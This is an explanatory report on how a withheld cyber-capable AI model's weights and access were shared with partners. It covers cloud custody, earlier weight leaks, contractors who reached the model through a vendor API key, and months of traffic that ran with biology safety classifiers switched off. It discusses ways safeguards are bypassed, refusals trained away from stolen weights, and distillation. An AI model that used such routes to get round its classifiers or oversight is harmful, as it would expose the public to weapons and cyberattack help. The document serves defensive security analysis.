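# Securing a Withheld AI Model's Weights When Partner Organizations Use It

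## What is shared when a withheld model is opened to partners?

A withheld AI model is one that its developer has decided not to offer to the public because of what it can do. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave access only to selected outside organizations, its partners, so that they could find the flaws in their own systems before attackers did. By June 2026 it had about 200 partners, including technology companies, a bank, and operators of power and water systems.

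Partners normally receive only permission to use the model, not the file that contains it. Both need protection, because somebody could copy the file or use the model with borrowed or stolen permission.

### Weights, requests and classifiers

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the program huge amounts of text and practice tasks and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the answers, so the file ends up containing everything the model has learned.

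To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialized processors, usually many working together in a datacentre. A program then uses the weights to answer a request one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anyone who has the weights, a suitable program and enough hardware can do this without the developer's consent or a connection to the developer's machines.

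Most customers use the model through an application programming interface (API) and never receive the model's weights. Their software sends requests over a network to a model running on someone else's machines and receives only the outputs, no matter how heavily they use it.

Since every request passes through machines that the customer does not control, the developer can put checks in its path. The most important is the blocking classifier, a second model that reads requests and answers and stops those it judges dangerous. The classifier is separate from the main model's weights. Developers also train the main model itself to decline certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train a version that no longer does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company evaluated some risks on such a version, a "helpful only" variant with no safeguards.

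### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The company had never held such a review before. Testing then showed that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, without human guidance. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model together with a restricted programme for using it.

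Two examples from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) illustrate the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. The maintainers have since fixed these flaws.

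The model had limits in April. In outside testing, an early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The same version failed in a simulated industrial environment and found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox (a sealed-off test machine). Some of those limits did not last long. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had tried a newer version on its two simulated networks. The model completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

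Anthropic withheld the model because of a judgement about cyberattacks, not because a rule required it. The company stated that the decision did not follow from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic remained free to loosen the restriction as its judgement changed, and later did so several times.

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device maker Apple; the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would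 pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million received. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which affects who holds the weights. The offer covered only API access and did not give participants a copy of the model.

The first partners, however, could use the model with very few restrictions. Anthropic's classifiers sorted their traffic into three categories: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, and everyday security work such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers monitored all three categories without blocking any, because Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to work unhindered and considered the release small enough to allow it. The protection in April therefore came from choosing partners carefully and monitoring what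 they did.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the new members included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

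The case for sharing the model rests largely on what these partners found. Between April and July they reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partner figures come from a survey of only some members, and Anthropic believes the real effect is at least five times larger.

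### Mythos and Fable: one set of weights

In June 2026 Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes them in their system card as configurations of a single model with the same weights, with additional safeguards in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Those safeguards are mostly blocking classifiers. When they flag a request to Fable 5 as concerning cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. Before release, an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats all the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, although the UK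 AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks such tricks are probably impossible to rule out and aims to make them slow and expensive.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also had identical weights, as R&D World reported, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one underlying model. In April Anthropic was withholding the model itself, but since June the public has used the same weights with the classifiers switched on, and Anthropic has withheld only the option to run them with the classifiers off. A thief who copied the weights from a machine serving Fable 5.2 to ordinary customers would therefore have Mythos 5.2. The number of machines that need protecting grows with public demand for Fable, even if Mythos has few partners.

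### Who may use Mythos now

Anthropic then widened access in two further steps. In August it built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest when users can prompt and steer the model directly, and much lower when they receive only a specific product such as a patch. Claude Security customers get repairs suggested by Mythos 5 but cannot ask it for an exploit.

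In the second step, on 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a parallel scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on weaker Claude models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that it did so because the public models block most cybersecurity work, and defenders need the same abilities that attackers want. The merged programme has three tiers, and the limits below come from the current rules, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

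| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming suspected vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations |
| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organizations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organizations only, with in-depth review alongside the US government | Up to 25 |

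All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and the newest version, Mythos 5.2. Higher tiers have looser safeguards, so a Defense Access user is blocked more often than a Specialized Access user on the same model. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new application. According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), they also keep the models they were already using on their old terms. Biomedical researchers have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Claude Security also now runs on Mythos 5.2. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2.

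Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as available to "vetted organizations", but independent researchers and bug hunters on an ordinary paid plan can also apply through the Defense Access programme. They need a government photo ID, a description of their security work, and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The price has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens. Between April and October, Mythos-class access expanded from about 50 hand-picked institutions to anyone who can pass an identity check and show a suitable purpose, although individuals get it with more of the safeguards in place than the first partners had.

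OpenAI restricts its cyber-capable models in a similar way to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organizations to decide who could use them. At least some of OpenAI's protections also sit outside the model. R&D World describes a test in which OpenAI set GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards to observe without intervening. In Anthropic's comparison tables, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of simulated attacks and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two were scored on different sets of tasks, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

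### Stolen weights and unauthorized use

An outsider who gets a partner's login or API key can send requests to the running model, as unauthorized people did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Like the partner's own requests, these go through any classifiers that apply to the account and appear in any records the developer keeps. When the developer notices, it can close the account, which ends the intruder's access without leaving them a copy of the weights.

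How much protection this gives depends on the account. An intruder using an April partner's credentials would have been monitored but not blocked. Today a stolen Specialized Access account would be more useful to an intruder than a stolen Defense Access account, for the same reason that fewer people are given one. Revocation also does nothing about answers the intruder already has. An exploit keeps working until somebody fixes the flaw, and an intruder with enough time could even train another model on the answers, slowly and partially copying the original.

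The developer still controls the model and can withdraw access to it. In June 2026, soon after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both, and Anthropic switched them off for its customers. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the government's approval. A company can suspend and restore access like this only if the model runs on machines it controls, or on those of a host that will act on its instructions.

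If someone steals the weights, the developer cannot see their requests or close their account to stop them. The thief can run the model on their own hardware without the classifiers, and can train away the refusals that remain. They can also make more copies, pass them on, and keep using them for as long as the hardware lasts. Even if the developer discovers the theft the next morning, it can warn people and rush out patches, but it cannot retrieve the stolen copies.

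This loss is also limited. Running a frontier model at any scale takes expensive processors and skilled staff, which many criminals can't obtain, though a state or a large company could. The advantage of having a copy also shrinks with time. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, a copy of the April weights would be most valuable in its first year, while defenders were still fixing the flaws it could find.

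Each new partner brings more staff, accounts and keys, and so more ways to use the model without permission. But a partner adds to the risk of weight theft mainly if it stores or runs the weights, or has a connection that leads to the machines that do.

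## Who holds the weights under each form of access?

A partner can use a withheld model through the developer's own API, through a cloud platform, through a copy installed on an isolated network, or by receiving the weight file from the developer. These arrangements differ mainly in how many organizations become custodians, meaning organizations whose machines store or run the weights. Cloud platforms have two rows in the table below because either the cloud company or the developer may run the model.

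| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can change the safeguards | Who sees the traffic | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer's authorized staff, and possibly the owner of any rented machines | The developer | The developer | All access |
| Cloud platform, run by the cloud company | The cloud company, as far as its own controls allow | The developer sets them and the cloud company installs them | The cloud company, and on some platforms the developer | Access, with the cloud company's help |
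| Cloud platform, run by the developer | The developer, and possibly the owner of the machines | The developer | The developer | All access |
| Isolated installation | Whoever administers the machines | Whoever administers the machines | The customer | Updates and support |
| Weight file handed over | The recipient | The recipient | The recipient | Only the legal right to use it |

The cloud platforms open to Glasswing partners were Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry.

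### Why most partners never needed the file

Anthropic expected the first partners to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and servers, and carry out authorized attacks on their own systems. For each task, the partner's software holds the code, sends the relevant parts to the model and acts on the answers. A local copy of the weights would not help partners find more flaws, and they would have to buy hardware to run the model and then guard the weights. Partners found the flaws they had reported by July using only API access.

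Of the roughly 200 partners in June, at most three (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also hosted the model for others. The rest could expose login credentials or the model's answers, but not the weights, because they did not hold them.

Even a developer's own API may run on other companies' machines. According to the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic's list of firms that process its customers' data includes the Google, Amazon and Microsoft clouds as infrastructure for all its products. Because the list is about customer data, it does not prove that all three clouds store every model. But any cloud that runs a model has the weights in its machines' memory, so it is a custodian too.

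### How the cloud companies separate developer, host and customer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered Mythos Preview on Bedrock from the day Anthropic announced it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). AWS itself runs the models on Bedrock. It keeps each developer's models in a separate account (a walled-off part of its cloud with its own permissions). The developer cannot enter that account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS therefore holds a working copy of the weights on machines that Anthropic's staff cannot log in to, and customers can reach only the API.

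AWS also restricts its own staff. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* shows that the company served Mythos Preview only through Mantle, its newest software for running models. Mantle's lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, describes the design in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS left out the remote-login tools administrators normally use, so no employee can sign in to the machines. Mantle accepts only software updates with valid signatures. The parts that handle weights also produce a signed measurement of the software they run, which lets AWS detect tampering. This is one use of confidential computing, which keeps a machine's owner from easily reading what runs on it.

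Liguori's firmest promise is that AWS has removed every technical means for its operators to read customers' prompts and answers. The post is less specific about the weights. Someone who could get harmful code approved and signed might still reach them, and a control on running machines doesn't protect a copy in storage or on its way to AWS. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic published, also covers only the time when a model is answering requests and leaves out problems such as insecure backups. Mantle makes it much harder for a host employee to casually copy the weights, but partners and the public rely mostly on AWS's own account of how well it works. People disagree about whether such employees count as insiders.

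Amazon used, tested and hosted Anthropic's models. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog wrote that the company had used Mythos as a Glasswing member and that its attack-testing team had helped Anthropic improve Fable's protections. She also announced that Fable 5 would return to Bedrock after a period of unavailability, so the June suspension had applied to copies on AWS's machines as well as Anthropic's. She did not say whether AWS had deleted its copy during the suspension or only stopped answering requests. Either would have stopped an intruder with a stolen login from using the model, but only deletion would have protected the weights from someone inside AWS's systems.

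Bedrock's rules on who can see customers' prompts and answers have changed twice. For earlier models, both stayed inside AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required customers to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. The security research firm Securosis objected that many customers had chosen Bedrock so that model developers would never see their data. AWS has since reversed the rule. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it now shares no content with model developers, and its own staff do any human review that a developer requires.

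Those rules name the Fable models but not Mythos, and AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* still tells customers to turn on the old sharing setting. Since AWS states that the setting no longer shares anything, Anthropic probably receives no Mythos traffic from Bedrock. If so, only AWS could notice a Bedrock partner misusing Mythos, even though Anthropic knows the model better.

Google Cloud explains that its customers send requests to Google's endpoints and manage no machines. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes two versions, one that Google fully manages and one that Anthropic manages. Google presumably holds a copy of the weights in the version it manages. Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for all versions of Mythos for up to 30 days, lets authorized employees look at flagged prompts, and can suspend a customer. Mythos 5 customers must also agree to share this traffic with Anthropic,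 so both companies can monitor the same partner. These traffic rules do not specify which Google employees could read the weights.

Microsoft sold access to Mythos Preview, but in April it did not run the model. Microsoft said that Anthropic hosted and managed Claude, while Microsoft provided the endpoint customers connected to. Karnam Venkata Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, described the same division of work on 29 April: Anthropic operated the models on its own infrastructure, and Microsoft handled identity, billing and API management. Offering Mythos Preview in Foundry therefore did not in itself make Microsoft a custodian of the weights.

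That began to change in June, when Microsoft added an option in which its Azure cloud does all the processing, including the work on the graphics processors, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported. Microsoft says Anthropic still operates the model under this option. Microsoft operates OpenAI's models itself, as InfoQ (2026) pointed out. An Azure-hosted Claude model is therefore in the memory of Microsoft's machines, while Anthropic controls the software. If the option includes Fable 5, Microsoft's datacentres also hold the weights of Mythos 5, because the two models share them.

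The platforms also differ in how easily someone could steal a partner's access. Microsoft leaves the choice of who gets access to Mythos entirely to Anthropic and accepts only company logins, through its Entra ID service. These logins can require a second proof of identity, and they stop working when the employer closes the account. In its setup instructions for Mythos Preview, AWS tells users to create a long-term API key. Anyone who copies such a key can use it until it expires or somebody cancels it.

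### Isolated installations and the classified tests

An isolated installation is a copy of a model on a network with no connection to the internet. Governments use such networks for classified work, and some companies use them for industrial equipment. Since requests cannot leave the network, the weights have to be stored inside it.

Several developers have done this with other models. In May 2024 Microsoft disclosed that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a cloud for US intelligence agencies that is cut off from the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Google sells its Gemini models to run on a customer's own premises, including sites with no outside connection.

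When the model is installed on machines the developer doesn't run, whoever administers them can usually read the weights unless the hardware prevents it. In a classified cloud, the administrators may be the cloud company's security-cleared staff, and in a government laboratory they may be the laboratory's own staff. The developer sees none of the traffic, and its classifiers work only if the installation includes them and the administrators leave them on. The developer can stop sending updates or build an expiry date into the software, but an administrator who can read the weights can run them with other software.

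It is not publicly known which arrangement US agencies used for Mythos. In June, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) summarized an Associated Press report that intelligence agencies had used the model to test their own classified systems and found vulnerabilities within hours. The account relies on one unnamed official, who did not claim that the model had exploited the flaws that quickly or that anyone had broken in from outside.

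Constantin's article does not say where the weights ran, who operated them, or whether a copy stayed behind. The agencies could have used a model outside the classified network, but they would have had to send it details of secret systems, which secrecy rules make unlikely. It seems more likely that they used a copy inside a classified cloud or on an agency's own machines. Anthropic had already begun offering earlier Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies this way in November 2024, through the software company Palantir, on AWS machines approved for secret data. AWS's public listing for Mythos Preview shows only Northern Virginia and Melbourne, but a public listing would probably leave out classified datacentres.

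If a copy ran inside a classified network, at least one more organization held the weights, and Anthropic could not have switched that copy off remotely when it suspended the models in June. If the agencies instead reached a model elsewhere through a controlled connection, Anthropic or a cloud host could still have switched it off.

### What happened when developers lent weights

Developers have shared model weights with selected outsiders before, though those models were far weaker than Mythos. OpenAI did so in 2019, and no leak is publicly known. Meta's weights leaked in 2023, and those of the French company Mistral had leaked by early 2024.

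OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. In May it began sharing the larger versions with selected researchers, and in August it named four research partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. The partners worked under a non-commercial agreement, and OpenAI published a template of the agreement for other developers to reuse.

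The Middlebury researchers used their access to train versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing and see how convincingly it could imitate several ideologies. This required changing the weights, and OpenAI had no service at the time that let them do so remotely. OpenAI released the full model publicly in November 2019, so the partners had to protect the weights for only about six months. Two researchers at Brown University had already published their own reconstruction of the model in August. The episode shows that a few institutions can hold a model's weights for a few months without a known leak when the weights are not worth much to a thief.

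Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It approved researchers one by one and sent them the files under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. On 3 March, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link for downloading the models through BitTorrent. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server that a company could shut down.

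Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to the files, and some complied, but copies kept circulating. By 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Meta has not publicly named the person who leaked the files. It had sent identical models to many approved researchers, so the leak could not be traced from the files alone. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to ask how it had assessed the risk. The following month, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

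Mistral's case is closer to Project Glasswing because it involved a small number of business customers. On 28 January 2024, an unknown user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's unreleased commercial models. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 so it could start working quickly with a few customers.

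According to Mensch, the leaked copy was watermarked (it carried a hidden mark) and quantised (its weights were stored with less precision to save space). A mark that differs between customers can show whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral traced the leak this way, but the tracing came after the file was public. Mistral did not try to recall the model, and Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster might consider giving credit. A mid-sized version of the file was about 40 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap memory stick, and within days other users had converted it into new formats.

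Three cases are too few to estimate how often weights leak. But the Mistral case shows that choosing a few commercial partners is not enough to prevent a leak, because one careless or overexcited employee can release the weights. In both leaks, the developer still had legal rights over the file and could have sued people who used it, but it had no technical way to control the copies.

### Would supervised access be enough?

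Some partners have reasons to want the weights, and the best supported is that the weights allow deeper testing. Someone with only an API can study what a model writes, but not the internal calculations behind it. With the weights, a tester can remove the model's trained refusals to see what it would do for a determined attacker, or look for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Stephen Casper and colleagues made this case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

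Testers can do most of this without taking the file away, provided the developer grants them enough access. The developer can give them a version without refusals, like the "helpful only" variant of Mythos Preview. It can also retrain a copy on data the testers supply, or let them examine the model's internal activity on its premises. Casper and colleagues themselves proposed arrangements of this kind to limit leaks. Testers lose some independence, because the developer can watch their experiments and limit their tools, and could in principle give them a different model from the one it sells. Signed measurements like those in Mantle could help guard against that substitution.

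It does much less for sovereignty, the wish of a government or company not to depend on a foreign supplier for something essential. The US government's order in June cut off customers everywhere, and a European power company that relied on the model to find flaws in its systems would have had no say. Hosting in the customer's region helps less than it seems to. InfoQ found that the Swedish endpoint for Claude on Azure could pass requests to machines anywhere in the world. Even a model that really runs in Melbourne, as Mythos Preview could on Bedrock, is controlled by an American company that must obey American orders.

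No form of supervision can fully solve this, because the customer wants to be free of the developer's power to cut off access, and that power also protects everyone else when a login is stolen. A contract that promises notice before a suspension, or a weaker open model kept in reserve, would soften the loss of access. But a government that insists on a copy nobody can withdraw is asking for the weights, and the developer has to decide whether it trusts that government to guard them indefinitely.

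A company with an isolated network can often use a hosted model by copying its source code out, having the model check it, and carrying the repairs back in. This doesn't work when the code is secret or when the model has to probe a live network. Those cases require an isolated installation, but the customer does not have to receive the weights as an ordinary file. The developer or a vetted host can run the machines on the customer's site, seal the hardware, and remove it when the work ends. The customer can then use the model without a connection, but the weights must be protected at one more location.

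## How did unauthorized people reach Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, a small group of unauthorized people reached Mythos Preview through an outside company that worked for Anthropic, not by breaking into Anthropic's own network. They used a contractor's access to send requests to the model, starting on the day Anthropic announced it, and probably kept that access for about two weeks. They could read the model's answers but never had its weights.

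Anthropic hires companies known as data-labelling vendors to supply people who chat with its models, rate the answers and try to provoke bad behaviour. It uses the results to train and test the models. The vendors are a different kind of partner from the banks and software makers in Project Glasswing. Anthropic selected the Glasswing members itself, but it let the vendors vet their own staff.

### What Bloomberg reported in April

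Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April. A handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on 7 April, the day of the announcement, and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisal. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the evidence also included screenshots and a live demonstration.

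One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group worked out where to find Mythos Preview by combining this person's credentials with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared.

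The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model. The claim about cyberattacks has weaker support, because it came from an anonymous person who was apparently close to the group and had good reason to play down what it had done.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

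David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. He estimated that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies in the programme probably had access. His point about numbers is fair, but the forum got in through a contractor, not through a Glasswing member's staff. Lindner also argued that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. A state that looked might well have found the same weak point, but he offered no evidence that one did.

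### The API key in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers its models pose, was published on 14 August and describes a security breach involving its vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the breach. After an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, the company found that a handful of people working for its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to run models unrelated to their assigned work.

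The contractors' route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, adds that the flaw was in a platform for collecting training data, and that the contractors' requests went through the vendor environment rather than the production API that customers use.

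### One event or two?

The forum group and the contractors with the API key were probably involved in the same incident. The Next Web and ai.rud.is both describe the contractors without mentioning the forum group, so the connection depends on how well the details match.

| | Bloomberg's story and the follow-ups | Anthropic's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A handful of forum members, one of them a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
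| What they used | The contractor's credentials and leaked information | An API key obtained through a platform flaw |
| Where | A vendor's environment | A vendor environment, not the production API |
| How long they could use Mythos Preview | From 7 April until at least about 21 April | Roughly two weeks |
| How Anthropic learned of it | A report from outside, by 21 April | A tip from outside, in April |
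| How it ended | Access still open when Bloomberg reported | Contained within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |

The timing is the best evidence that Bloomberg's story and the August report describe the same event. Bloomberg's story came 14 days after the announcement, and according to the August report, Mythos Preview was exposed for about the same length of time in the same month. The place also matches. The tip may have been Bloomberg's request for comment, or whatever prompted that request.

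The accounts of how the access ended may be consistent, although they appear to conflict. The group could have demonstrated its access to Bloomberg before Anthropic learned of it, and Anthropic could have shut it off around the time the story appeared. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but he was repeating Bloomberg's report from two days earlier, so his article doesn't show that the access outlasted Anthropic's response.

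The difference in who was involved is harder to explain. Bloomberg described a forum in which one member was a contractor, while Anthropic described several contractors and didn't mention a forum. If this was one event, the contractors probably shared their access with friends, and the August account leaves that out. The different descriptions of the contractors' jobs matter less, since rating a model's answers could be called either data labeling or model evaluation.

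It is also possible that Anthropic had two break-ins and described only one. The August report has no chapter on cyberattacks, as ai.rud.is points out, and Anthropic discussed the API key in the part about biological weapons. An intrusion unrelated to biology might not have had an obvious place in the report. But it would be quite a coincidence for two separate groups to reach the same withheld model through vendors in the same two weeks, and two break-ins would reflect worse on Anthropic than one.

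### What the group could take

According to The Next Web, nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. These are Anthropic's own findings, but the one about the weights is unsurprising because an API key does not give access to the weight file.

Anthropic could also end the access, and did so within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then the contractors had had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic found out because someone outside the company spoke up. If the contractors had instead copied the weights on the first day, ending their access two weeks later would not have stopped them from using the model.

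Stolen keys are a problem beyond this case. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems and staff. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, and it gives this as one reason to keep records longer.

The contractors kept whatever answers they had already received. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that a biological weapons plot was unlikely but worried far more about distillation. How serious distillation would be depends on how many answers the contractors collected.

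Unlike an ordinary customer's requests, the April group's requests to Mythos Preview ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had been running its vendors' traffic without those classifiers for almost a year, so nobody had to defeat them.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic first deployed models with these blocking classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web reported that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, which vendors' staff use to talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

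The cause was a single setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so staff received no warnings and had no list of suspicious conversations to check later. They had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what people had asked.

Anthropic had also relied on the vendors to decide who was trustworthy. It acknowledged in the August report that many of them lacked screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about. It added in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, for example in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Asking about dangerous pathogens would have looked like part of a red-teamer's job.

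The gap differs from the API key incident because these 50,000 people had authorized access. Anthropic gave them a less protected service than it intended and did not notice. No one stole a login, so even perfect password checks would not have helped.

Most of the 133 million exchanges were with weaker models. They cannot have involved Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's own staff began using an early version only in late February 2026. But the same setup served Mythos Preview once it reached the platforms, so contractors could use a model withheld from the public, with one of its main protections missing.

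The later bug bounty for Fable 5 tested only whether people could trick its classifiers, so Anthropic would have learned nothing from it about traffic that never passes through them. thezvi similarly concluded that when someone claims to have got past a model's classifiers, there is a good chance they found a way around them instead of tricking them.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The company now says it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk at the time. It has changed its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist. That last point matters most for partners, because if Anthropic could overlook a group a thousand times as numerous as its first 50 or so Glasswing organizations, it may also have overlooked smaller ones.

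### How Anthropic checked for misuse

Once Anthropic found the gap, it had to work out whether anyone had exploited it. It ran Claude Sonnet 5, another of its models, over the messages that people had sent during the eleven months, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The Next Web gives the results:

- Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them, which left 440 from elsewhere.
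- Deliberate red-teaming exercises accounted for 378 of those 440.
- That left 62 with no such explanation.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could help with both legitimate research and a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

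The review was a sensible way to search far more text than people could read, and only 62 transcripts came out of 133 million exchanges. This is reasonable evidence that vendors' staff were not using the models for weapons work on any significant scale, but much weaker evidence that no single person was.

The review of the red-teaming transcripts is the weakest part. Anthropic identified a red-teaming job as a likely way in for an attacker, but its staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. If those 30 were a random sample of the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and five of the 378 belonged to a real attacker, the sample would miss all five about two times in three. A few people could have read all 378 in perhaps a week, which seems like little time given what was at stake.

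The search also covered only the transcripts that Anthropic had kept, as ai.rud.is notes. It examined what people wrote but not what the models answered, so it would be hard to catch a careful person who got a harmful set of answers by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. Any transcript that Sonnet 5 misjudged never reached a human reader.

Anthropic's main reassurance is that serious help with a biological weapon would take sustained, repeated conversations over weeks. Thezvi disagrees, because someone who is already well advanced may be stuck on one problem that a single good answer could solve. Anthropic is probably right about beginners, who need help with everything. Thezvi's case is rarer but more dangerous, and short conversations don't rule it out.

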